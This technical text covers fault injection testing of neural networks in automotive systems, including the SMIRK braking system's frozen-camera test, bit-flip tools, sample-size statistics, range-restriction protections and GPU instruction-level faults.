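*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system for a driving simulator. SMIRK's camera supplies 10 frames a second, and its top speed is 70 km/h. When the radar finds an object less than 4 seconds from collision, the network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. The following test uses these figures, but the test itself and all its other numbers are illustrative.

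Suppose the image freezes just as a pedestrian comes within those 4 seconds. The car is travelling at $v = 19.4$ m/s and can brake at $a = 8$ m/s². The driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning. To stop in time, the driver must get the warning within

$$4 - \frac{v}{2a} - 1.5 \approx 1.3 \text{ seconds}$$

The term $v/2a$ is the braking distance, $v^2/2a$, divided by the speed. The software's detection time and reaction time must together fit within the 1.3 seconds. The test sets stricter limits, to leave a margin:

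| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Time between frames | 0.1 s |
| Consecutive repeats before the software reports a frozen camera | 3 |
| Expected detection time, from the last genuine frame | 0.3 s |
| Maximum detection time | 0.4 s |
| Maximum reaction time after detection | 0.2 s |

The test runs on the controller that the product will use, since timing depends on what else that controller is doing:

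1. For the golden run, the tester replays a recorded drive in which a pedestrian steps onto the road. The detector must find the pedestrian, and the software must not report a camera fault.
2. The tester replays the drive again. From a chosen moment, a small program placed before the freshness check replaces each new image with the last genuine one, for 2 seconds.
3. The software must reject each repeated image as stale. After the third repeat, it must report a frozen camera.
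4. Within another 0.2 seconds, it must mark pedestrian detection as unavailable, block any new braking command that relies on the camera, and warn the driver.
5. When genuine images return, the function must stay off until ten good frames have arrived in a row.

SMIRK's hazard analysis supports reacting with a warning rather than emergency braking. It rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and braking for no reason as almost uncontrollable. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) likewise lists spurious stops as the hazard when a test vehicle's camera sends no image. A car without a driver would need another reaction, such as slowing down using its other sensors.

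The tester should inject two versions of the freeze. In the first, the camera resends the whole message, including the counter and timestamp. In the second, only the pixels repeat and each message has a new counter and timestamp, as might happen if the image buffer stops updating while the transmitter keeps working. A sequence check will miss the second version, but comparing the pixels should catch it, because sensor noise makes two identical live images very unlikely. If later processing slightly alters the copies, the software has to allow for small differences, and then it may mistake a quiet scene for a frozen one or overlook a real freeze. *A Novel No-reference Video Quality Metric for Evaluating Temporal Jerkiness* (2014) found that its freeze detector had trouble with two videos of mostly slow, smooth motion. The test therefore needs a recording from a car standing still at night,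 which must not set off the alarm.

The effect of a frozen image also depends on when it freezes. The system may miss a pedestrian if the last genuine image shows an empty road, or brake for a traffic cone that the radar has picked up if the image shows a pedestrian who has since left. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used a probabilistic model of the driving system to choose the scenes and faults most likely to be dangerous. Of the 561 faults it selected, 460 led to safety hazards.

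The test has 100 runs, with 25 starting moments for each combination of the two freeze versions and two scenes. The system passes only if it meets both time limits in every run, never starts braking because of a repeated image, does not warn the driver after a single isolated repeat, and raises no alarm in the golden runs or the stationary recording. No failures are allowed because the code has a specified reaction and no acceptable error rate. The network's accuracy hardly matters, and the test of the fault handling would be just as informative if a dummy program that returned prerecorded detections replaced the network.

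### Safety cages and the battery experiment

A safety cage is a component that monitors an AI model and can block its output. The term covers quite different designs. In the electric-car battery system that Skoglund and colleagues studied, the cage is a simple monitor without AI. SMIRK's cage combines hand-written rules with an anomaly detector, a neural network that rejects images unlike the training data. In an earlier description, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), SMIRK signals the human driver to take over after such a rejection.

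SMIRK's cage would probably not detect a frozen frame. The system runs the cage only after the network reports a pedestrian, so it never checks an old image of an empty road. It would check an old image of a pedestrian, but such an image looks like ordinary training data. None of the eleven steps in SMIRK's published process checks the age of the image. The rules might detect a conflict with the radar, but a counter would be a much simpler safeguard.

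The battery model that Skoglund and colleagues tested is a recurrent neural network, a type that processes a sequence of readings in order. It bases each estimate on 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The team took a published, already trained model and its laboratory dataset, and permanently set one bit of one input to 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. They did this for 62 of the 64 bits in each number, which makes 372 combinations of input, bit and stuck value. For each, they compared the $n$ estimates $\hat{y}_i$ from corrupted data with the estimates $y_i$ from the original data, using the root mean squared error:

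$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

The fault-free estimates serve as the golden run here, not the battery's true charge.

Faults in voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The size of the change in the data was a poor guide to the size of the error. Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than they changed the other inputs, yet temperature faults had the smallest effect on the estimates. The team suggests that the model weights its inputs differently, in a way outsiders cannot easily see.

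The number format explains much of the remaining variation in the results. The software scales every input to between 0 and 1, and in this dataset bits 3 to 10, which belong to the exponent, were always 1. Fixing them at 1 therefore had no effect, while fixing the highest of them at 0 reduced the input to almost nothing and produced large errors. Fixing bit 11 at 1 multiplies a value between 0.25 and 0.5 by four but leaves a value between 0.5 and 1 unchanged. In the voltage data, this fault had a significant effect only once the charge had fallen below about 44%, so a short test on a full battery would have missed it.

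These results can help an engineer design input checks. Quadrupling a value between 0.25 and 0.5 takes it to 1 or above, so a range check would catch nearly all such cases. A value forced to almost zero stays within the permitted range and could be mistaken for a real low reading, so detecting it requires another check, such as whether the voltage still changes when the current does.

The experiment did not test whether the safety cage works, because Skoglund and colleagues injected faults only into the model's inputs and left evaluation of the monitor to future work. They also skipped the sign bit and the top exponent bit, because the resulting values might be large enough to raise exceptions in the program instead of changing the estimate. That was reasonable for measuring the model's sensitivity, but an interface test should examine how the program handles such values. A faulty voltage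 sensor that feeds both the model and the monitor may make both wrong at the same time, so a full test would inject faults both before and after the point where the signal splits.

### Faults and unusual inputs

An interface fault violates the interface's specification, for example because an image is late, incomplete or in the wrong format. Injecting such a fault tests whether the system detects the problem and reacts safely. An unusual but valid input, such as an image of a pedestrian in a carnival costume, meets the specification but differs from the images the network usually receives. It tests whether the network generalises to new examples, in this case by still detecting the pedestrian.

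Possenti and colleagues similarly divide sensor problems between two car safety standards. They assign hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262. Fog, spray and other outside conditions fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of a system that is working as designed. The toolkit's term for all of these is "faults", so a team that uses it should sort the routines by standard before reporting results. If half the injected "faults" are rain and fog, the detection rate for the whole set is a poor measure of how well the error-handling code works.

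The same image can belong to either group, depending on the product. People often turn their phones sideways, so a phone app should cope with an image rotated by 90 degrees. In a car with a fixed camera, the same rotation means something has gone wrong. Requirements can also move a case from one group to the other. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applied simulated camera failures to six car detectors and a self-driving agent, and found that even slight changes to the image could alter the agent's decisions. It suggests that training on altered images might help networks tolerate such failures. If a team trains a network on images altered to show lens scratches and requires it to keep working with a scratched lens, the scratched-lens test becomes a test of generalisation, and its result is a detection rate over many images.

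Some situations need both tests. A cracked lens may let in moisture, which blurs the image on cold mornings. The diagnostic code should report the crack within a set time. Until it does, the car depends on the network, so the team also needs to know how many pedestrians the network misses in blurred images.

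## Changing weights and activations in software

While a fault at an interface changes the numbers that enter or leave a network, a fault in the chip can change the numbers inside it. Engineers can imitate a chip fault on an ordinary computer by overwriting a weight or an activation while the model runs. The result is an estimate of how often such a change alters the answer, rather than a pass or a fail. The experiments can also show which numbers most need protection.

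### How the tools flip a bit

PyTorchFI and TensorFI are fault injection tools for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used software frameworks for neural networks. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MRFI*, present a more configurable tool for PyTorch. To imitate a transient fault in an activation, a tool of this kind works as follows:

1. It runs the unchanged model on a set of test images and stores the answers as the golden run.
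2. It picks a layer, one number in that layer's output and one bit of that number, usually at random.
3. It attaches a hook to the layer. A hook is a small function that PyTorch runs each time the layer finishes, before the next layer starts.
4. It runs the model again. When the chosen layer finishes, the hook flips the bit, and the remaining layers calculate with the altered number.
5. It compares the final answer with the golden run, logs the result and removes the fault.

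To inject a weight fault, the tool overwrites the stored weight before inference starts. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) kept each weight fault in place for a set of 1,000 images but chose a new activation fault for every image. This matches how long each kind of bit flip would last in real memory.

Models in PyTorch usually hold floating-point numbers, even if the product will use integers. MRFI can convert a layer's values to integers, flip a bit and convert them back. It can also inject many flips at once, at a chosen bit error rate (the share of bits that are wrong). MRFI draws the number of flips for each run at random from a Poisson distribution. If the rate works out to an average of 0.6 flips per run, some runs get no flip and others get one or more, whereas rounding 0.6 to a whole number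 would give every run the same number of flips.

Injecting faults by changing weights and activations in software is fast. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a set of inferences on a GPU took 86.8 seconds without faults and 87.9 seconds with one fault per inference. They say simulating the hardware often takes tens to thousands of times as long as a normal run.

The original TensorFI copies the network's graph of mathematical operations and replaces the operations in the copy with versions that can also inject faults. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar tool and its use on a classifier for traffic signs. Flips in the results of additions did more damage than flips in the results of multiplications, even though the network had fewer additions. The likely reason is that the network's activation function ended with an addition, so a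 wrong sum went straight to the next layer. A tool that only alters the outputs of whole layers would not have shown this difference.

Their second tool works on whole layers. It runs the network up to the chosen layer once, stores the results for every image, and starts each experiment from there. This saves a lot of time but can take 100 GB of memory, and it only works if the layers form a single chain. Many modern networks split into branches that rejoin, so resuming from one layer also requires the fault-free results from the other branches. *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) introduced TensorFI+, which maps these connections and calculates the missing branches before it continues.

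### How many injections are enough

One layer of a small network for reading handwritten digits has 3.2 million weights. Each weight has 32 bits, and each bit could be stuck at 0 or at 1, which makes 205,520,896 possible faults. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of faults in this network on 37 images, at about 47 milliseconds an image. At that speed, testing every fault in the layer on all 37 images, one after another, would take more than 11 years.

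They tested a random sample instead, and used a standard formula for its size:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error, and $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The share of faults that cause a failure, $p$, is unknown before the experiment, so experimenters usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

The formula comes from the margin of error for a share estimated from a random sample:

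$$e = t\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Solving this for $n$ gives the sample size. The last fraction corrects for the part of the population that the sample covers. When $N$ is very large, that fraction is close to 1 and the population size drops out:

$$n \approx \frac{t^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.01^2} \approx 9{,}604$$

Ruospo and colleagues needed 7,128 injections for a layer with 27,648 possible faults, but only 9,604 for one with 205 million. Running the larger sample takes less than five hours.

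The margin of 1% means one percentage point either way. That is precise enough if 20% of faults cause a failure, but far too coarse to estimate a rate of one in 100,000. If 2,000 of the 205 million faults were critical, a sample of 9,604 would have about a 9% chance of including any of them, so most experimenters would report no failures.

Zero failures still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a share $r$ of all faults cause failures, the chance that $n$ random injections are all harmless is about $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So zero failures in 9,604 injections shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.03%. The example layer could still contain up to 64,000 critical faults. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million injections without a failure.

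A uniform sample also tests important and unimportant bits equally often. Each of the 32 bit positions gets about 300 of the 9,604 injections, so the margin of error for a single position is nearly six percentage points. Experimenters who already suspect certain bits can sample each position separately. A tool named BinFI uses a form of binary search. Larger changes to a number generally do more harm, so once a flip in one bit proves harmless, the tool can skip bits that would change the number less.

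The formula does not account for the images also being a sample. A fault that has no effect on 37 handwritten digits may change the answer for the next one.

### Which faults change the answer

Engineers long regarded neural networks as naturally resistant to faults because the computation is spread across so many neurons. According to Ruospo and colleagues, studies in 2017 and 2018 changed this view by showing that a single wrong bit can change a network's answer. One of the most cited, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, by Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), linked silent data corruption mainly to bit flips that produce very large values, such as flips in the high exponent bits. Later experiments also adopted its main measure, which counts a corruption when the network's top-ranked class changes.

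Geissler and colleagues measured the effect of bit flips on the image classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They injected one flip per image, in any of the 32 bits, and repeated a set of 10,000 injections ten times. A flip in a weight turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 1.8% to 2.4% of cases, and a flip in an activation did so in 1.3% to 1.6%.

The top exponent bit accounted for at least 99.5% of the wrong answers from weight faults. Trained weights lie close to zero, where flipping this bit makes a weight enormous. The next three exponent bits are nearly always 1, so flipping one of them only moves the weight closer to zero. On average, about 2% of random flips changed a correct answer. Only one random flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit, which means that about 57% to 77% of the flips there changed a correct answer. The average therefore describes the danger poorly, because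 it combines one very sensitive bit with 31 that hardly matter.

Activations are less predictable than weights because they vary with the image and are often larger. Flips in the top exponent bit caused 96% of the wrong answers from activation faults in ResNet-50, but 40% in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet. Flips in the other exponent bits and the sign bit caused the rest. No flip in a fraction bit of a weight or activation caused a wrong answer.

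*Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference* (Rahman, Laskar and Li, 2024) extended the 2022 study and injected 1,000 activation faults at each bit position. The five highest exponent bits were the most sensitive in nearly every network the paper describes. Permanent faults follow the same pattern. In Ruospo and colleagues' experiments with stuck weight bits, every fault they classed as unsafe was in the exponent. Their broad definition of unsafe includes faults that leave the answer the same but change the network's confidence in it by more than 5%.

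The number format also affects how many bit flips a network tolerates. Huang and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights of VGG-16 at increasing error rates. With fixed-point formats, which are integers that share one scale across the whole network, classification errors rose sharply at a rate of around one flipped bit in a million. The network tolerated fewer flips in 32-bit floating point and more in an integer format with a separate scale for each layer. A shared scale has to cover the largest values in the network, so the top bit represents a large amount even in a layer whose values are all small. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, so one bit in a million is around 2,000 flips, far more than one particle would normally cause.

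Results for layers agree less well. The table distinguishes convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, from fully connected layers, which are usually near the end of the network and use each weight once.

| Study | Network | Injected fault | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruospo and colleagues | digit classifier | stuck bit in a weight | convolutional layers |
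| Ruospo and colleagues | Tiny YOLO, an object detector | stuck bit in a weight | first convolutional layer |
| Rahman and colleagues | four image classifiers | flipped bit in a layer's output | first and last layers |
| Beyer and colleagues | traffic-sign classifier with 12 layers | flipped bit in a layer's output | last layer |

In the digit classifier, the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. Ruospo and colleagues note that earlier work on transient faults found the opposite. The results may differ partly because a convolutional layer applies a faulty weight at every point of the image, while a bit flip in one of its activations initially affects only one point.

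The results also depend on the input. Ruospo and colleagues tested Tiny YOLO on only seven images, and a crowded picture of horses led to many more unsafe results than the others. In one case the faulty network reported a single sheep. They conclude that engineers must analyse each network separately, and that even an update to the weights could change the result. A sensitivity ranking from one release is therefore weak evidence about the next.

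The number of values a fault changes is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. When Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in the first layer of VGG-11, nearly all the values in the fully connected layers changed at least slightly. But accuracy stayed at 76.49% after an activation fault and fell only to 76.34% after a weight fault.

### Hardware faults and ordinary mistakes

Image classifiers make mistakes even without faults, which raises the question of whether rare hardware faults matter in comparison. Laskar and colleagues, and later Rahman and colleagues, compared mistakes with and without faults in 30 models. They grouped the classes in two large image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, by how a self-driving car should react to them. Mistaking a child for a car or a flower counts as safety-critical, while mistaking a truck for a bus does not. For each model, they injected 3,000 faults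 while it processed images it had previously classified correctly and 3,000 while it processed images it had got wrong. Each fault flipped one bit in the output of one layer.

The flips left between 96% and 99% of predictions unchanged. But when a prediction did change, it was more likely to change in a dangerous way:

| Image collection | Safety-critical share of ordinary mistakes | Safety-critical share of changes caused by faults |
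|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | about 20% | about 37% |
| ImageNet | under 10% | about 26% |

Rahman and colleagues reported that the safety-critical share of misclassifications was 2.3 times as high for fault-induced errors as for ordinary ones on CIFAR-100, and 4.1 times as high on ImageNet. Ordinary errors usually involve similar classes, and the models confused apples with pears, and babies with girls or boys. A flipped bit can change the calculation arbitrarily, and some of the faulty models classified a man as a mushroom or a baby as a snail. The safety-critical share was still higher for faults on the whole when the team grouped the ImageNet classes in two other ways.

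These ratios compare shares among wrong or changed answers, not total numbers of dangerous mistakes. Hardware faults probably cause fewer dangerous mistakes overall than the networks make without faults. ResNet-50 misclassified about 25% of the ImageNet pictures without any fault. If 6% to 8% of those mistakes were safety-critical, as the study found for its ImageNet models, that is 1.5% to 2% of all pictures. Injected faults changed 1.7% of ResNet-50's correct answers. The highest safety-critical share of such changes for correctly classified ImageNet pictures, under the study's main grouping, was 38%. Even at that share, safety-critical changes would occur in only about 0.6% of the inferences with a fault, and almost no inference on a working chip has one.

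There is still a case for protecting networks against transient faults. Developers can reproduce an ordinary mistake and retrain the network to reduce it, but a transient fault may leave no trace, and it can occur even when the image is clear. People can also disagree about which errors are dangerous. Rahman and colleagues treat mistaking a flower for a child as merely overcautious, whereas the hazard analysis for the SMIRK braking system rated braking for no reason as almost uncontrollable.

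### Keeping activations within their normal range

Most of the harmful flips create huge numbers, so engineers can catch them with a simple range check. They run the fault-free network on many images, record the smallest and largest activation at selected points, and add a check at each point that catches any value outside the recorded range. Geissler and colleagues used 143,000 training images to set the limits. In ResNet-50, the upper limits lay between about 1 and 45, depending on the layer, so a value of $10^{37}$ is easy to recognise.

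The check detects most faults that lead to a wrong answer. Among weight faults that did so, about 99% or more pushed at least one activation out of range. The check also flags some harmless faults. In VGG-16, about 18% of the alarms from activation faults occurred in runs where the answer was still correct.

What the network should do with an out-of-range value $x$ is less obvious. Ranger, an earlier method, replaces $x$ with the nearest limit:

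$$r(x) = \min(\max(x, T_{\text{low}}), T_{\text{up}})$$

Another method, which Geissler and colleagues call Clipper, sets $x$ to zero. They also tried Backflip, which uses the size of the value to guess which bit flipped and picks a replacement based on that guess.

The comparison of the methods used flips only in the sign and exponent bits, which made failures about four times as common as flips across all 32 bits did. With ten weight faults per image, at least half of the unprotected networks' answers were wrong. Clipper and Backflip cut the failure rate for weight faults by a factor of more than 50, to about 1% or less. For activation faults, they cut it by a factor of more than 38, to below 0.5%.

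Ranger worked well for most activation faults but gave much weaker protection against weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A faulty convolutional weight can corrupt a large part of a layer's output. Ranger sets the corrupted values to the top of the normal range, where they probably still act as a strong signal, whereas setting them to zero removes the signal.

Geissler and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that classified road users in traffic-camera images. With activation faults, common dangerous errors included labelling pedestrians as background. Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 91% of cases of the most frequent dangerous confusion, and the other confusions fell roughly in proportion. This matters because removing only harmless errors would lower the error rate without improving safety.

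Range restriction does not need retraining, but it cannot detect a wrong value that lies within the limits. The limits depend on the images that engineers used to set them, so an unusual but valid scene could exceed them. Range restriction also cannot repair every undefined result, such as a not-a-number value. For these cases, Geissler and colleagues assume that the system can repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback. All the evidence for these benefits comes from injected data faults, so they may not extend to faults elsewhere in the chip.

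### From a wrong number to a moving car

A wrong output does not always cause an accident, because the next camera frame may correct it or the steering software may smooth it out. Some experimenters therefore connect the faulty network to a simulated car and let it drive.

Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, tested two systems in the driving simulator CARLA. Learning by Cheating is a research system that drives without human help, and openpilot is a driver assistance system that relies on a human to take over when needed. In most runs they flipped two bits of one weight, because common error-correcting memory cannot correct a double flip.

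Learning by Cheating alone has 680 million places for a single flip, so they compared random injection with a targeted method. The targeted method estimates the importance of each weight as

$$I = (g\,w)^2$$

where $w$ is the weight and $g$ is its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the network's error. They then injected faults into the 500 or the 50 most important weights. A hazard meant following another car too closely or leaving the lane by more than a set distance.

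| System | Weights with injected faults | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | random | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Learning by Cheating | 500 most important | 12% | 12% |
| Learning by Cheating | 50 most important | 14% | 14% |
| openpilot | random | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| openpilot | 500 most important | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| openpilot | 50 most important | 22.7% | 0.5% |

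Neither system had a hazard in its fault-free runs. The percentages for important weights measure how well the search works, not how often a random hardware fault would cause a crash.

Every hazard in Learning by Cheating ended in an accident because that system has no safety checks. Openpilot had few accidents because it often handed control back to the driver, so its low rate depends on a driver who responds in time. Its checks also missed many of the worst faults. Faults in the 50 most important weights caused hazards almost nine times as often as random faults did. Yet openpilot handed control back in only 18.3% of runs with those faults, compared with 21.4% of runs with random faults.

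Schmedding and colleagues added Ranger to Learning by Cheating and examined four faults in detail. For two faults in layers 10 and 30, the accident rate fell from 100% of runs to zero. For a fault in layer 37, every run still ended in an accident, and for one in layer 38, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.4%. Layers 37 and 38 are so close to the output that the value Ranger substitutes goes almost directly into the planned path, and even a value at the edge of the normal range can cause the car to leave the road.

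Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, used a two-step method named TIARA to reduce the number of simulated drives. They tested YoloP, a network that detects objects, drivable road and lane markings. First they flipped the most significant bit of each of its 7.94 million weights in turn and measured how far each flip moved the estimated centre of the lane on three still images per scenario. Then, for each scenario, they simulated a 23-second drive with each of the 1,000 faults that had the largest effect.

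The nine scenarios combined three road situations with daylight, night and rain. In the first step, faults in 19 of the network's layers never changed the lane estimate, partly because some of those layers serve other tasks, such as finding objects. A fault in those layers might still make the network miss a pedestrian, which this experiment would not have detected.

In the lane-centring tests, the car left its lane in two cases in daylight, three at night and nine in rain, which Hegde and colleagues report as 0.2% to 0.9% of the simulated faults. The steering controller corrected most of the other faults, although some caused violent movements first. In one run, the steering angle reached 45 times its fault-free value. The car was moving at only 12 km/h, and the team expects more failures at higher speeds.

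The study's conclusion wrongly describes the 0.2% to 0.9% as a share "out of the vast universe of possible faults". The figures apply to the 1,000 faults that looked worst in the first step. The sample-size formula requires a random sample, so it does not support the confidence level that the study attaches to these figures. The study notes that the selection was not random and calls the figures pessimistic.

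The selection seems to work. In daylight, the largest sideways acceleration was 0.44 m/s² among 200 faults that the first step had rated as low-impact, compared with 6.37 m/s² among 200 high-impact ones. But even if the 200 low-impact faults were a random sample, up to 1.5% of the low-impact group could still have serious effects under the $3/n$ rule. The two steps clearly save time, since simulating a drive for every fault would have taken about 40 times as long.

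Hegde and colleagues then ran the network on an embedded computer for vehicles, connected to the simulator and a separate steering controller. Ten selected faults produced two lane departures, the same number as in pure simulation. This result supports their model of how the car reacts to a wrong lane estimate, but it does not test their model of hardware faults, because they still changed the weights in software on a computer that was working properly.

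### What software injection leaves out

PyTorch runs every layer in the right order and stores every result in the right place, so a tool that changes one weight or one activation cannot imitate a fault in the control logic, such as one that makes the chip skip part of a calculation. The tool also has no access to the running totals inside a multiply-accumulate unit, because PyTorch exposes only each layer's finished output.

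Software injection also has difficulty representing faults in shared hardware. How the compiler divides a layer among the chip's units determines which neurons a faulty multiplier affects. A tester can inject the resulting pattern of errors in software, but must first get it from a lower-level model of the chip. Ruospo and colleagues add that these patterns do not generalise, because they depend on how the work is scheduled and on the particular hardware. Injecting faults into randomly selected weights is no substitute, since there are practically endless combinations and no statistical basis for choosing among them.

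Huang and colleagues compared MRFI with Saca-FI, a tool that injects faults into a simulated neural network chip. With both tools, the high exponent bits accounted for most classification errors on VGG-16, and accuracy fell in a similar way as the number of flips increased. Huang and colleagues attributed the remaining differences mainly to how data moves through the chip and how the compiler arranges the work. The comparison provides reasonable evidence that software injection can stand in for flipped bits in stored data, but little evidence about faults in control logic.

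Even for stored data, the results depend on details outside the network. Error-correcting memory would repair a single flipped bit in a weight, so injecting that fault only matters for unprotected memory. Geissler and colleagues also found that infinite and not-a-number values appeared slightly differently on CPUs and GPUs, which they attribute to shortcuts in GPU arithmetic.

Finally, software injection cannot tell how often faults occur. It estimates the chance of a failure once a fault has happened, and a safety case needs the product of two numbers:

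$$\text{failure rate} = \text{fault rate} \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{fault})$$

If the memory that holds the weights has a fault rate of 500 FIT and 2% of the faults change the answer, the failure rate from this source is 10 FIT. With a fault rate of 5,000 FIT, the same network and injection results give a failure rate of 100 FIT. The fault rate has to come from the chip's manufacturer, radiation tests or records of chips in use.

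## Injecting faults into the processor's instructions

PyTorch represents a network as layers, which the chip executes as machine instructions. Each instruction reads a few numbers, performs one simple operation and stores the result. Instruction-level fault injection corrupts these results while the program runs on a real, fault-free chip. This is still software fault injection, but unlike a tool that edits weights, it can also corrupt the results of instructions that calculate memory addresses or determine which code runs next.

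### How a tool corrupts an instruction

A GPU program consists of kernels, functions that many threads execute in parallel. The GPU runs the threads in groups of 32, called warps, on processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each thread has its own registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. An instruction reads its source registers and writes the result to a destination register.

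NVIDIA's *NVBitFI* adds code to a compiled program as it runs, so the tester does not need the source code. This is useful for neural networks because PyTorch hands much of the calculation to ready-made GPU libraries. To imitate a transient fault, the tool works as follows:

1. It runs the program once without a fault and lists the kernels and instructions that the GPU executes.
2. It picks one execution of one instruction at random. The GPU may execute the same instruction millions of times in a run, and only one of those executions will be faulty.
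3. It inserts a small function directly after that instruction.
4. When the chosen execution comes, the function changes the destination register. It can flip one bit or two adjacent bits, or replace the whole value with zero or a random number.
5. The program carries on with the wrong value, and the tester compares its output with the golden run.

The order of kernels may change between runs, so a position from the first run may belong to a different instruction in the second, as Jia, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *TensorDynamic*. Their tool chooses the target and injects the fault in the same run.

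To simulate a permanent fault, a tool must inject the error every time the program uses the faulty part. *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs* (Guerrero Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda, 2025) adapts NVBitFI to do this. The adapted tool simulates a stuck register bit by adding a function after every instruction that writes to the register, which forces the bit to 0 or 1. The tester specifies the multiprocessor, thread, register, bit and stuck value.

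The tool imitates a faulty arithmetic unit by corrupting every instruction of a chosen type that would run on that unit. If the fault is at the unit's input, it changes the source registers before the instruction runs. If the fault is at the output, it changes the destination register afterwards. For tensor cores, which multiply small matrices, the tool must corrupt four registers to imitate a single faulty output, because one matrix instruction on the GPU in question passes through the tensor core four times.

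Tools of this kind depend on NVIDIA's instruction set. *BitIR* (2026) instead injects faults into an intermediate form of the program, before the compiler translates it for a particular GPU. The tester can therefore compare the same fault on different kinds of GPU. However, the method cannot imitate a stuck bit in a physical register, because the compiler has not yet assigned values to physical registers.

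### Wrong addresses and wrong branches

A GPU uses the same arithmetic units for the network's numbers and for bookkeeping, such as calculating positions in memory. Suppose a table of weights has 1,000 columns and a thread needs the weight in row 3, column 20. It calculates the position as 3 × 1,000 + 20 = 3,020. If the bit worth 1,024 flips, the position becomes 4,044 and the thread loads the weight in row 4, column 44. That is an ordinary weight, so a check for unusually large values may well miss the error. If the bit worth $2^{30}$ flips, the position is over a billion, which is probably outside the program's memory, in which case the GPU stops the program.

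A tester could imitate the first error in PyTorch by swapping one weight for another, but would need to know which weights the faulty address mixes up, and for which threads. The second error has no equivalent in PyTorch.

Faults can also change which instructions a thread executes. A predicate register holds a true-or-false value that determines whether a thread runs certain instructions. If the value is stuck, the thread may skip a calculation or take the wrong branch. In experiments by Guerrero Balaguera and colleagues, such faults mainly crashed the GPU through illegal memory accesses, and fewer than 10% seriously reduced a network's accuracy.

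Those experiments covered more than 160,000 permanent faults in ten networks. Faults in the integer multiply-add operation, which GPU programs often use to calculate addresses, reduced accuracy by up to 80% relative to the fault-free network. Faults in floating-point multiply-add and in tensor cores reduced it by up to 20%. The network's own numbers are mostly floating point, so a test that changed only those numbers would have missed the more damaging integer faults.

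An earlier experiment shows how often permanent faults stop the program altogether. Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs*, ran LeNet, a small classifier for handwritten digits, with faults in one multiprocessor:

| Faulty part | Crash or hang | Wrong digit | Right digit, changed scores | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers (desktop GPU) | 64.1% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
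| Integer unit | 24.8% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 66.6% |
| Floating-point unit | 4.0% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 91.6% |
| Special function unit | 16.9% | 10.4% | 3.0% | 69.7% |

The special function unit calculates functions such as exponentials. The team tested only ten registers, chosen because the networks used them often, so the measured crash rate is probably higher than it would be for an average register.

On a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer, register faults crashed LeNet in 74.8% of runs. The team attributes this to the Nano's GPU having a single multiprocessor, which has to run everything, while the desktop GPU has 38. Guerrero Balaguera and colleagues found that the libraries also choose different kernels for the same layer on the two GPUs. Results from a desktop GPU are therefore weak evidence about the embedded chip in a product, even when the network is identical.

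### Testing the same protections in two ways

If the two kinds of injection differed only in the failure rates they gave, engineers could still use the faster one to choose between protections. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening Strategies* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this works for permanent faults, using LeNet5 on handwritten digits, and MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

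The experiments compared each unprotected network with three protected versions, all of which limit activations. Ranger, the range restriction method from the earlier experiments, moves out-of-range values to the nearest limit. Swap ReLU6 replaces the network's activation function with one that never exceeds 6. Adaptive Clipper limits the activation functions and fine-tunes the weights.

For the application-level tests, the team changed weights and activations with a version of PyTorchFI. For the instruction-level tests, it used a version of NVBitFI to imitate stuck bits in the registers and arithmetic units that one thread uses. It did 10,496 runs with register faults and 1,536 with faults at the inputs and outputs of arithmetic units. The instruction-level tests took about 96 hours on one desktop GPU, while the application-level tests took about three hours, though on a much larger cluster.

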